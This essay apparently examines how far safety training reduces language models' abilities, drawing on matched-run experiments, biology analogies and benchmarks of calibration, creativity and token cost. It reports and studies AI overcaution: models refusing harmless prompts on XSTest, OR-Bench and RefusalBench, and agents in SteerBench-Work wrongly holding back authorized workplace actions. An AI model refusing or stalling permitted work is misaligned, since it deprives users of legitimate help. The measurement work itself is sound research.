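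The paper's headline gain of 30.2 points for the model trained on rewritten examples is measured against the badly damaged model trained on short refusals. Average accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than before safety training. The share of safe replies was also slightly lower than with the original examples (96.3 percent against 99.5), so part of the benefit may come from changing the model less. With STAR-1, a more carefully written safety dataset, rewriting raised average accuracy by only 3.4 points, from 40.7 to 44.1. Rewriting a fixed one-sentence thought probably makes it longer, more varied and more familiar to the model, and the experiment does not show which of these changes helped.

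The original loss may also be smaller than it appears. In this paper, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 19.2 on MATH-500, but Mou and colleagues measured the same model at 71.2. The scoring seems to depend heavily on how a model writes its answers. Some of the fall from 81.4 to 10.2 after training on short refusals could therefore come from correct answers written in a form that the scoring missed.

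**Verifiable rewards.** Sun and colleagues mix reasoning problems into the safety training and check for conflict at every step. Let *g*ₛ be the direction of the safety update and *g*ᵣ the direction of the reasoning update. If their dot product is negative, the safety update would make reasoning worse, so they replace it with

gₛ − (gₛ · gᵣ / |gᵣ|²) gᵣ

This subtracts the part of the safety update that opposes the reasoning update. The remainder is at right angles to the reasoning update, so a small enough step along the remainder should leave reasoning on those problems nearly unchanged.

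The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell by only 0.68 points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rose by 1.45. But the larger model dropped from 39.76 to 33.73 on LiveCodeBench. Without the reasoning problems it scored 30.13, so the protections prevented less than half of the loss. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues choose reasoning problems whose updates conflict least with safety. This keeps the safety update strong but leaves out the problems on which performance most needs protecting. Over-refusal also rose, as described earlier.

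The results from the four methods are good evidence that a large loss is avoidable, at least in models of this size and on these tests. They are weaker evidence that the loss is zero, because each method has at least one exception and the researchers were testing their own methods.

### What a before-and-after test leaves out

The starting model has often already had some safety training. Niu and colleagues and Mou and colleagues began with versions of Llama and Qwen that their developers had trained as assistants, and these already refused many harmful requests. Any ability that the developers' safety training had removed was missing from both the before and the after scores. These experiments therefore measure the cost of adding more safety training to a fairly safe model, not the total cost compared with a model that has had none.

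The test also doesn't measure the improvement that other training could have produced. The SafeChain models were trained on 40,000 long replies by a much larger model. If Jiang and colleagues had used the same computing time to train on 40,000 of that model's solutions to mathematics problems, the mathematics scores might have risen a good deal.

The measured loss can also depend on when researchers retest the model. Mou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in three rounds, adding new kinds of attack each time. With full training on preference pairs, its MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 53.26 after the first round, 52.87 after the second and 44.65 after the third. Testing after the second round would have shown a loss of less than two points, compared with almost ten after the third.

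Measuring too early can also overstate the loss of accuracy, because later training may reverse it. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy straight after refusal training, but a developer could then train the model on mathematics problems. If the model had only learned to think too briefly, a little practice might restore most of the 31 points. That practice might also weaken the refusals, since training on harmless examples can make a model less safe. A developer who wants to know the final effect has to test both accuracy and refusals in the finished model, and count the extra training as part of what was needed to make it safe.

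## Training matched models with and without safety data

Researchers can measure how safety data affects a model's capabilities by training two models the same way, except that only one gets the safety data. Testing a single model before and after training doesn't show how capable it would have become with the same training but no safety data. Plant biologists similarly compare matched plants with and without disease resistance to find out whether the resistance harms the plant in other ways.

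### One gene of difference

Plants carry *resistance genes*, which let them recognize particular microbes and fight them off. When disease is present, a gene's benefit can hide the harm it does to the plant. Biologists therefore grow the plants without the disease and compare lines that differ, as far as possible, only in the resistance gene.

The second condition is hard to meet by ordinary breeding, because a plant that inherits a resistance gene also inherits the genes next to it, and one of those could be what lowers the yield. *The fitness costs to plants of resistance to pathogens* (Burdon and Thrall, 2003) describes an experiment that avoided this problem. Tian and colleagues inserted RPM1, a gene that protects the weed *Arabidopsis* against a bacterium, into a susceptible variety. They placed it between two short DNA sequences that let them cut it out again, which gave them pairs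 of lines that differed only in RPM1. They grew four independent pairs in a field trial, and *New tools for characterizing early brown stem rot disease resistance signaling* reports that the site was free of the bacterium. The plants with the gene produced 9 percent fewer seeds on average.

RPM1 may harm plants more than most resistance genes do. An earlier review that Burdon and Thrall cite covered 88 studies of resistance to diseases, plant-eating animals and herbicides. About half showed some harm to the plant, and the average loss was 3.5 percent. The losses from several genes may also not accumulate. Many wheat varieties carry four to six genes against stem rust alone, and if each of five genes lowered yield by 9 percent, the plant would lose 38 percent of its yield, which breeders would be unlikely to miss. Developers also teach models several kinds of safe behavior at once, so the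 capability lost to one kind, measured alone, is a poor basis for estimating the total loss.

*The immune receptor XA21 causes semi-male sterility and grain loss in rice* (de Toledo Franceschi, Vergish and colleagues, 2025) found a far larger cost from a gene that protects rice against bacterial blight. It compared one line that makes a modest amount of the XA21 protein, another that makes more, and control plants engineered the same way but without the gene. None of the plants were exposed to the bacterium. At a daytime temperature of 24°C, the control plants filled 79.5 percent of their grains, the first XA21 line 30.5 percent and the second 2.7 percent. Otherwise the plants looked normal.

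The researchers also traced part of the cause to a shortage of jasmonates, a group of plant hormones, in the flowers of the XA21 plants. In many of these flowers, the anthers failed to open and release pollen. Spraying the plants with a jasmonate largely restored the opening. This looks more like a functional conflict than a shortage of resources, since the plants needed a hormone rather than more food.

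In a hot summer greenhouse, the same lines produced about as much grain as the controls. A comparison of well-matched plants can therefore miss a drawback that doesn't arise in the conditions where they were grown.

### Why one pair is not enough

Genetic engineering often inserts a new gene at an unpredictable place in a plant's DNA, where it may damage another gene. *Reverse Genetics in Ecological Research* recommends using several independently engineered lines, because two random insertions are very unlikely to do the same damage.

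In *Transgene × Environment Interactions in Genetically Modified Wheat*, Zeller, Kalinina and colleagues (2010) inserted the same mildew-resistance gene into four lines of wheat and compared each with a close relative that had not inherited it. In the field, two of the lines yielded up to 56 percent less than their controls, while another was very similar to its control. If the researchers had tested only one pair, they might have reported a large yield loss or none at all. In the greenhouse, the four control lines also differed in yield, although none of them had the gene. Zeller and colleagues suspect that growing the original plants from cultured cells had changed them.

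In AI, training runs with different random seeds serve the same purpose as independent lines. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Changing the seed slightly changes the model and its scores, even when the data stays the same. Suppose a benchmark score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. Even if safety data had no effect, a single run with it and a single run without it would differ by two points or more about 16 percent of the time. With five runs of each kind, the averages would differ by at least two points in fewer than one in 500 experiments.

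Researchers can also train both models in a pair with the same random seed, so that the shared examples arrive in the same order. This resembles removing the resistance gene RPM1 from a plant while leaving the rest of its genome unchanged.

### Two runs that differ in 20,000 examples

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, trained two matched models from Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. Both learned from the same 60,000 instruction-following examples, spread evenly over six languages. One also got 20,000 more instruction-following examples. The other got 20,000 English safety examples, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that resemble them. The researchers mixed each additional set in with the shared examples.

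They then gave both models harmless requests that look harmful, 300 in each language, and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini choose the more helpful of the two replies. The cost of safety training, in their definition, is the *win rate* of the model without safety data, meaning how often the judge preferred its reply. This was 57.9 percent in English, 43.8 in Vietnamese, 41.5 in Chinese, 41.4 in Arabic and 39.5 in Thai. The average outside English was 41.6 percent. (They left out Korean, the sixth language, because the small models often wrote broken Korean.)

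The paper treats the two models' win rates as adding up to 100 percent, which implies that a tie counts as half a win for each. Two equally helpful models would therefore score 50, so 57.9 is a modest preference for the model without safety data. The score doesn't show how much worse the other model's replies were. That model could have refused 16 percent of the requests and tied on the rest, or it could have been slightly worse on many of them.

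The capability losses in the other languages may be low because the safety training had no effect there. All of the safety examples were in English, and a model that doesn't become more cautious in Thai won't lose capability in Thai through caution. Yoon and colleagues think this is what happened, and say the same of the larger released model in the Qwen3 family. A figure for capability loss therefore means little without a measure of how much safer the model became in the same language.

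This explanation is incomplete, though. If the safety training had no effect in Thai, the win rate should be near 50, but it was 39.5. The judge preferred the safety-trained model even though the other model had seen more Thai, so something else in the safety examples seems to have improved the replies. The ordinary examples came mostly from people writing in their own languages, and the replies in the safety data may have been longer or better organized, which the model then carried over to other languages. If so, the model presumably had the same advantage in English, where it would have offset some of the loss in quality from caution. Caution would then have reduced the quality of the English replies by more than the 57.9 win rate suggests, and masking would have occurred even within a matched pair.

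With 300 prompts, the choice of prompts alone could move each win rate by up to about six points either way, so it probably doesn't explain the English result. But there was only one training run with safety data and one without, and another pair of seeds might give a different gap. The test also covers only one sort of request, so it doesn't show whether the safety-trained model became worse at algebra. Testing the same two models on algebra could help settle that.

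### Four released models

The paper's main experiment covers larger models from four families. Developers don't usually release a version without safety training, so Yoon and colleagues compared each released model with a stand-in for one. The table gives the stand-in's win rate, averaged over three sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference |
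|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training generally reduces capability more for people who use other languages than for English speakers. The Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 results fit this well, but Llama 3.3 shows little difference on average, and Qwen3 shows the opposite. The matched pair, also from the Qwen3 family, agrees with the Qwen3 result in showing the largest loss in English. Yoon and colleagues take this agreement as support for the stand-in method, but with five languages, English would rank first by chance one time in five.

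The figures for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are all below 50, which means the judge preferred the released model in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English. The released models may have been preferred partly because the stand-ins were somewhat weaker. On a set of multilingual tests, the Gemma stand-in averaged 62.2, against 66.0 for the released model. The differences between languages are more trustworthy than the figures themselves, provided that the stand-in is equally weakened in each language. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison with ordinary requests that don't look harmful. The gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. This suggests that most of the gap comes from requests near the boundary of what the model will answer.

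The claim that Qwen3's safety training did not take effect outside English is harder to accept. The released model gave unsafe answers to 6.7 percent of harmful requests in English and to between 3.5 and 10.2 percent in the other five languages. In Thai the rate was the same as in English, yet the measured capability loss was 12 points smaller.

Refusals accounted for most of the loss on the hardest set of requests. On the other two sets, the released models refused only slightly more often than their stand-ins, and much of the loss came from less detailed answers, which a count of refusals would miss. For example, when asked how to check that security cameras work, a safety-trained model listed ten steps, while its stand-in listed fourteen, including testing connected alarms and recording the results. When both models answered, the judge's reasons for its choice mostly concerned how usable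 and complete the replies were. However, those reasons cover wins by either model, so they partly reflect what this judge favors in any reply.

The judge seems reasonably reliable. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of replies each, and they agreed with the judge 88 to 93 percent of the time when both picked a winner. Differences in reply length explain part of the result. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the extra capability loss outside English fell by about 30 percent for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5.

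### Matched runs in pretraining

Tice and colleagues made their change much earlier, in pretraining, where matched runs are very expensive. Each of their runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. They added stories and articles in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well, often after considering the alternative. They used 5 billion tokens of this text in the main stage of pretraining and 500 million in a shorter second stage.

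The researchers trained the baseline model on the same web text without the added documents. They also trained a version on text from which they had filtered most discussion of AI, and another with added documents in which the AI behaves badly. Two more versions got the good examples late, either in the second stage alone or in a brief extra stage at the end. All of the main versions then went through the same post-training, which included ordinary safety examples, so the comparison measures any loss of capability from the added documents beyond that from normal safety training.

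| Version | Average of seven tests | MMLU | ARC Easy (school science) | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49 | 53 | 85 | 66 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 48 | 53 | 83 | 65 |
| Good examples throughout | 45 | 51 | 74 | 55 |
| Good examples in second stage only | 47 | 47 | 83 | 58 |
| Good examples at the end only | 47 | 47 | 83 | 63 |

The average loss of two to four points hides larger changes on individual tests. Adding the documents throughout training lowered the scores on school science and physical common sense by 11 points each. Adding them late hardly affected school science but lowered MMLU by six points. It is unclear why the same kind of text would damage different abilities depending on when it is added, and some of this unevenness may be chance. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat runs with other seeds, and they note that changing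 the order of the data may have shifted the scores. They also cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but even small variations matter when the effect is only two points.

The main table of ability scores leaves out the model trained on synthetic text about badly behaved AI, which would have been a useful control. That model was trained on the same amount of synthetic text, on the same subjects, but with the opposite moral. If it also lost four points, the cause would be the synthetic text in general, not its examples of good behavior.

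### What the other model should learn instead

The two experiments used different controls. Tice and colleagues left the new documents out of their baseline without replacing them, so it trained on about one percent less text. Yoon and colleagues replaced the safety examples in their baseline with an equal number of ordinary ones.

The choice of control can change the result. Suppose a model scores 70 on a science test after the shared training alone, 71 if the developer adds safety examples, and 73 if the developer adds ordinary examples instead. The safety examples raised the score by one point compared with no extra data, but lowered it by two compared with an equal amount of ordinary data. The control with no extra data shows whether safety data damage a model. The control with ordinary data also counts forgone improvement, so it comes closer to measuring the full loss of capability.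 An experiment with all three models could report both figures and needs only one more training run per seed.

"Ordinary" data can also mean many things. For a mathematics test, 20,000 mathematics problems are a much stricter control than 20,000 casual conversations. The finance and programming examples that Mou and colleagues used controlled for narrow training in general. To isolate the effect of teaching caution, the two sets of examples should also match in language, length and style of reply. The odd results outside English suggest that Yoon and colleagues' two sets did not match closely enough.

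Researchers would learn more from testing several amounts of safety data than from comparing some with none. The two XA21 rice lines had different amounts of the protein, and the line with more lost much more grain. A developer could train models on 0, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 safety examples, adding ordinary examples to keep the total the same. A capability loss that grows steadily with the amount of safety data would be good evidence that the data cause it. A loss that appears only at the highest amount would suggest a threshold, as in *Analysis of a Plant Complex Resistance Gene Locus Underlying Immune-Related Hybrid Incompatibility*, where one resistance gene stunted *Arabidopsis* only in lines with high gene activity, and only in the cold. The developer would also have to measure safety at each amount, because the smallest might already make the model safe enough.

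Tice and colleagues' late versions were trained on about a tenth as many new documents as the version that got them throughout, and lost about half as much ability on average. The timing also differed, so this is not a clean comparison of amounts. The total amount also does not always determine the loss. Some rice plants make very large quantities of XA21 under the control of a different genetic switch, yet resist blight in their leaves and still set grain normally. Where and when a defense operates can matter more than its strength, and a model that is cautious only with requests that warrant it might likewise lose little ability.

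### Whether later training removes a cost or covers it

If matched runs reveal a loss, the developer will often continue training, and the lost ability may come back. Microbiologists have studied a similar recovery, called *compensatory evolution*, in drug-resistant bacteria. Resistance often slows a bacterium's growth, but later mutations can restore the growth without removing the resistance. For *Bacteria can compensate the fitness costs of amplified resistance genes* (2024), researchers bred 16 resistant mutants for 100 generations with the antibiotic always present, and most regained some or all of their lost growth.

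Faster growth alone doesn't prove that the cost has gone. The new mutations might help any bacterium, in which case one without the resistance gene would still grow faster. Testing this requires comparing the evolved bacteria with and without the gene. *Interaction with a phage gene underlie costs of a β-lactamase* (2024) made this comparison for a resistance gene on a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can gain or lose. The plasmid no longer slowed the evolved bacteria, and neither did the original plasmid when the researchers swapped it in. So changes in the bacteria's own chromosomes had removed the cost of carrying the gene.

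De Toledo Franceschi and colleagues describe two neighboring rice genes, one of which offsets the yield loss caused by the other. PigmR protects against a fungus but lowers grain weight by about 2 percent, while PigmS raises the share of filled grains by about 5 percent. Breeders have used the pair for more than fifty years with no overall loss of yield. PigmR still lowers grain weight, though, so a plant with only PigmS would presumably yield more, at least in a year without the fungus.

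Developers can tell the two cases apart by giving both matched models the same further training. In this invented example, safety training initially costs four points on a mathematics test:

| | Without safety data | With safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 80 | 76 |
| After, if training removes the cost | 84 | 84 |
| After, if training only covers it | 84 | 80 |

A developer who followed only the safety-trained model would see it recover from 76 to 80 in the last case and might think the loss had been temporary. Comparing it with the model trained without safety data shows that it is still four points behind.

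A model can also recover lost ability by becoming less safe. *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* (2019) describes bacteria in which new mutations restore growth and make the antibiotic work again. Similarly, the mathematics practice discussed earlier may restore a language model's ability but weaken its refusals. This would appear in the table above as a removed cost, because the table doesn't include safety.

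Whether further training has this effect seems to depend on the model and on how long the training lasts. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and science questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then less common. By the end, two models were about as safe as at the start, one was safer and the smallest was less safe. Some of the measurements were unreliable because models that had practiced answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered harmful requests that way too, and the automatic safety judge marked many of those replies as unsafe.

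## Abilities that standard tests leave out

A bumblebee's immune system uses energy to fight an infection. Moret and Schmid-Hempel (2000), in *Survival for Immunity*, measured the effect of this energy use without infecting any bees. They injected workers with molecules from the surface of the bacterium *E. coli*, or with sterile latex beads about the size of bacteria. Both set off an immune response, but neither makes a bee ill. Among bees with unlimited sugar water, at least 90 percent survived the next 72 hours at every dose, even at doses many times higher than those in the main experiment.

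In that experiment, Moret and Schmid-Hempel stopped feeding the bees an hour after the injection. Control bees, which had received only a salt solution, lived for 20.8 hours on average. Bees with an active immune response died at 1.56 to 1.75 times the control rate. (The paper's summary calls this a 50 to 70 percent reduction in survival, but a death rate 70 percent higher normally shortens life by much less than 70 percent.)

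Well-fed bees seem to compensate by eating more. Tyler, Adams and Mallon (2006), in *An immune response in the bumblebee, Bombus terrestris*, gave 25 bees the bacterial molecules and 25 a salt solution, then weighed how much honey water they drank. The bees with an immune response took in 7.5 percent more energy and were no more active. A researcher who counted only deaths would have missed this, and would also miss any loss of skill. According to *Immune-cognitive system connectivity reduces bumblebee foraging success in complex multisensory floral environments*, one such injection made bumblebees worse at foraging for at least seven days.

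Scarcity exposes a trade-off only if the scarce resource is the one that the traits compete for. In *Effects of variation in resource acquisition*, Richardson and Smiseth (2018) limited the food of female burying beetles as larvae, just before breeding, or at breeding. At breeding, some females got a mouse carcass of 3 to 8 grams and others got one of 23 to 28 grams. Females showed a trade-off between the number and size of their offspring only when the carcass was small. Hunger earlier in life did not reveal the trade-off. *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs* (Bliard, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that several species show no trade-offs when they can eat freely in captivity, while breeding harms wild Soay sheep most after harsh winters or when the population is dense.

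Most standard benchmarks don't test tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and they measure its results but not the resources it uses. Researchers who want to find out how much safety training reduces a model's capabilities should use harder tasks and measure both results and resources.

### Tests that are too easy

A test that nearly every model passes cannot show a loss. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between its skill, *s*, and the problem's difficulty, *d*:

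chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

If safety training lowers *s* by half a unit, the model's score falls to 38 percent on problems it used to solve 50 percent of the time, but only to 96.7 percent on problems it used to solve 98 percent of the time. The loss of skill is the same, but the easy test shows only about a tenth of the drop. Very hard tests have the same weakness, because a model that solved 2 percent of the problems can lose at most 2 points. A test is most sensitive when the model solves about half of its problems.

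Many familiar tests no longer separate the best models well. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, and that developers reported neither MMLU nor MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Developers may have other reasons for leaving out a benchmark, such as expense or marketing. Ulurmak and Kurban describe an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found this problem in 29 of them. New tests were not much better than old ones, with the problem affecting 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent of those more than five years old.

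MATH-500 may have missed a loss of ability in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which kept its score on that test after safety training but did worse on the harder LiveCodeBench. Safety training may instead have affected programming more than mathematics, but MATH-500 had little room to show a loss in either case. Leaked test questions can also hide a loss, because a model that has memorized an answer can still give it after losing some of the skill needed to work it out.

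### Harmless requests that look harmful

Harder problems alone would not reveal over-refusal, because few of them give a model a reason to refuse. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) observe in *OR-Bench* that a random sample of ordinary prompts produces very few refusals. Tests of over-refusal therefore use harmless requests close to the boundary of what a model should answer.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand that resemble harmful ones. Some use a violent word innocently, such as a request to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Others ask for the definition of a crime or about violence in a video game. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful counterparts, changing as few words as possible, so that a model could not appear well adjusted by answering everything. They read every reply themselves and separated outright refusals from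 partial ones.

| Model | Refused outright | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original instructions | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B without them | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B without them | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

The instructions are a short text placed before the user's question. Adding or removing them changed the same trained model's refusal rate considerably, so a high rate does not by itself show that training caused the refusals. Training is a likely cause of the refusals that remained in Llama 2 without instructions, but the study did not compare it with a version that had no safety training. XSTest also counts any direct attempt to answer as a success, however poor, so it would not detect the thinner answers that Yoon and colleagues found.

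By 2024, XSTest had also become too easy, since Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues built a larger test of 80,000 prompts automatically. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five that should be harmless, and three other models voted on whether the rewrites were harmless. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused. The test also includes 600 harmful requests to check whether models still refuse those.

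On the hard set, Claude 3 Opus refused 91 percent of prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8 percent, GPT-4o 6.7 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 3 percent. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). GPT-3.5 fits this pattern. Its refusals on the hard set fell from 57.4 percent in an early 2023 version to 12.7 percent in a 2024 version, but the later version refused only 62 percent of the harmful requests.

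These rates, like other over-refusal rates, are weak evidence about ordinary use, and some of the refusals may be correct. In an illustrative calculation, Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8 percent of the prompts that pass the vote are really harmful. At 1.8 percent, more than 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts would be harmful, and models are most likely to refuse those. Unless further checks removed them, they could make up a large part of the hard set.

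Newer tests cover professional work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or one from a tightly regulated microbe or a toxin. In May 2026, refusal rates for the harmless versions ranged from 0 percent for several models to 91.5 percent for Kimi K2.6. Grok 4.20 refused 3 percent of the harmless versions and 81.7 percent of the most sensitive ones, so a model can be cautious without refusing everything.

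Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9 percent of the harmless versions, and the later Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent. Both refused every request in the most sensitive group, so the extra caution brought no gain there. But researchers cannot attribute this rise to safety training, because Weidener and colleagues reached the models through the developers' public services, where separate filters may also block requests. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues interpret them as an effect of the whole service.

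Such filters can also distort ordinary benchmark scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked some test questions about biology, cybersecurity and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead, and evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had answered each one.

*Agents*, which are models that act through software tools, can also over-refuse by holding back authorized work. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests models on 106 workplace decisions, such as whether to send a debt notice. The model sees the evidence and must either proceed or hold the action for review. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, models wrongly held authorized work 28.1 percent of the time and allowed unsafe work 1 percent of the time.

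Many of the errors came from scenarios that resemble a famous failure. One is based on an Australian scheme that issued unlawful debt notices. When the evidence showed that the notices were unlawful, every model held them back. When signed checks showed that a single notice was lawful, 24 of the 30 combinations still held it back. The overall rate rises to 41.1 percent if the majority judgment of three independent raters determines what counts as authorized, and falls to 19.4 percent without the scenarios in which the test itself flagged a risk. Serdar and Mertayak tested released models, so their results include the effects of safety training, other training and any filters.

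Some developers report little over-refusal. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model and still handled harmful ones well. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These are the company's own tests, and a model could do well on them and still refuse too much in a specialized field such as protein design. But the results are evidence against the idea that safety training always makes a model noticeably overcautious.

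### Confidence, variety and villains

Accuracy also leaves out qualities of the answers themselves, such as calibration. To measure how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

A model that is 90 percent confident in every answer but right 80 percent of the time has a calibration error of 0.10. An equally accurate model that is 80 percent confident in every answer has a calibration error of zero. An accuracy test would score them the same, although a doctor or an investor would much rather rely on the second.

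The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The model averaged 73.7 percent on a collection of exams before post-training and 74.0 percent after it, but its calibration error on a sample of MMLU questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The exam scores showed no loss, even though the model's confidence had become a much less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct.

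Reinforcement learning can produce this result without any safety data. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer X is right 70 percent of the time and answer Y is right otherwise. Let *p* be the probability it gives to X. Pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next, so its average penalty is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is smallest at *p* = 0.7, which is the honest figure. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer produces an average reward of

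0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is largest at *p* = 1, so the training pushes the model toward complete confidence in X. Developers usually limit how far training moves the model, but training on algebra creates the same pressure as training on refusals. Worse calibration is therefore evidence that post-training harms the model's abilities, but only weak evidence that safety training does.

The loss of calibration may also be avoidable. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that post-training made models overconfident and their output less varied. They then blended the parameters from before and after post-training, much as Lin and colleagues had done to preserve other abilities. Some blends were more accurate than either original model and recovered much of the lost calibration.

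A related ability is knowing when not to answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Counting only correct answers would show an improvement, but Anthropic's net score, which accounts for errors, was slightly lower. That difference was within the margin of error.

Variety is even easier to overlook, because most tests grade one answer at a time. Imagine asking a model for 100 short stories and sorting them by plot. One way to summarize the result is the *effective number* of plots:

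effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared share of each plot)

If ten plots appear equally often, the number is 10. If one plot makes up 90 percent of the stories and nine others share the rest, it is about 1.2. A judge who read only one story from each collection might like both equally. Training may narrow the range of plots because, as in the reward calculation above, a model gets the highest reward by writing only the kind of story that scores best.

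*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares pretrained models with their post-trained versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output. The post-trained models favored 7 when asked for random numbers, and they became almost fully predictable in some rock-paper-scissors situations. Their poems were more pleasant but less original. Models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks, so a researcher who relied on the benchmarks would have drawn the opposite conclusion. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Most users want pleasant poems and a predictable assistant, and for them these changes may be an improvement.

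Playing villains is more closely connected to safety, because a convincing villain lies and manipulates. In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi and colleagues had models play characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains. The performances became less faithful as the characters became less moral. Models had the most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often played a subtle schemer as merely aggressive. General chatbot skill did not predict well how convincingly a model played villains, and models with strong safety training did particularly badly.

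We would expect this pattern if safety training were the cause, but it isn't proof. Training a model to be polite and helpful to customers could also make it a poor villain, and subtle villains may just be harder to write. To find out, developers could run the same test on matched models. Anthropic says that a "helpful-only" version of its model, with no safeguards, exists during training, and that some outside testers receive versions without harmlessness training. Developers with such versions could compare them on calibration, variety and role-play at little expense, even if the match isn't exact.

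### The price of an unchanged score

The well-fed bees survived as well as the controls but ate more. A reasoning model can likewise keep its accuracy after safety training by writing more before it answers, for example to reason about safety. If its average response grows from 6,000 to 6,900 tokens, the user pays 15 percent more for the same accuracy.

Counting tokens reveals this expense, and limiting them shows what happens to a user who cannot pay it. In this invented example, the two models are equally accurate when they can write as much as they like:

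| Token limit per problem | Accuracy without safety training | Accuracy with safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 61% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 76% | 73% |
| No limit | 82% | 82% |

A benchmark run with no limit on answer length would show no loss of capability, but the model would score seven points lower at a company that limits each answer to 4,000 tokens to save money.

Token limits can also make a test show a loss of capability that no user would experience. A model that is cut off in the middle of a calculation gets no credit, although it might have written less if the prompt had mentioned the limit. Extremely low limits are also not typical of how models are used, so the useful limits to test are those that customers actually set.

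Limiting a model's reasoning may also change its safety. Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning models gave safer replies when forced to skip their reasoning. Serdar and Mertayak found that more reasoning improved the decisions of some models that had judged poorly, but had no effect on some that already judged well, or made them slightly worse. Researchers should therefore measure both safety and capability at each limit, or they may see a gain in one and miss a loss in the other.

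Token counts from before and after safety training are more useful than comparisons between releases, because models are also becoming more efficient for other reasons. Anthropic reports that its newest model matches or exceeds Fable 5 on programming tasks for agents at about half the cost per task. Suppose better training cut the cost of a task from 100 cents to 50, and safety reasoning then added 10 percent. The customer pays 55 cents and sees a large saving, so nobody notices the extra five cents.

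Token use can also fall after safety training. If the models that Huang and colleagues trained on short refusals learned to think too briefly, a low token count would be part of the damage, not a gain in efficiency. Neither accuracy nor token use is therefore enough alone to show whether training has harmed a model's abilities.

### Searching until something turns up

A skeptic could object that a researcher who tests refusals, calibration, storytelling, portrayals of villains and token use will eventually find something that got worse, whether or not safety training reduces capabilities.

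The objection is right about the arithmetic. Suppose safety training has no effect at all, and a researcher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The remedy is to choose the measures before seeing the results and to require stronger evidence when there are more measures. The simplest rule is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 0.25 percent of the time. The rule is stricter than necessary when the measures are correlated, and it makes small real losses harder to detect.

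Weidener and colleagues chose their tests before they ran any models. Comparing three versions of Claude Opus in pairs takes three tests, so they lowered the significance threshold from 5 to 1.67 percent. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts went from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none went the other way. If a change in either direction were equally likely, all 23 would go the same way only about once in four million times. The true odds are less extreme because the prompts share templates and so are not fully independent, but the result would remain significant after correction for a very large number of measures.

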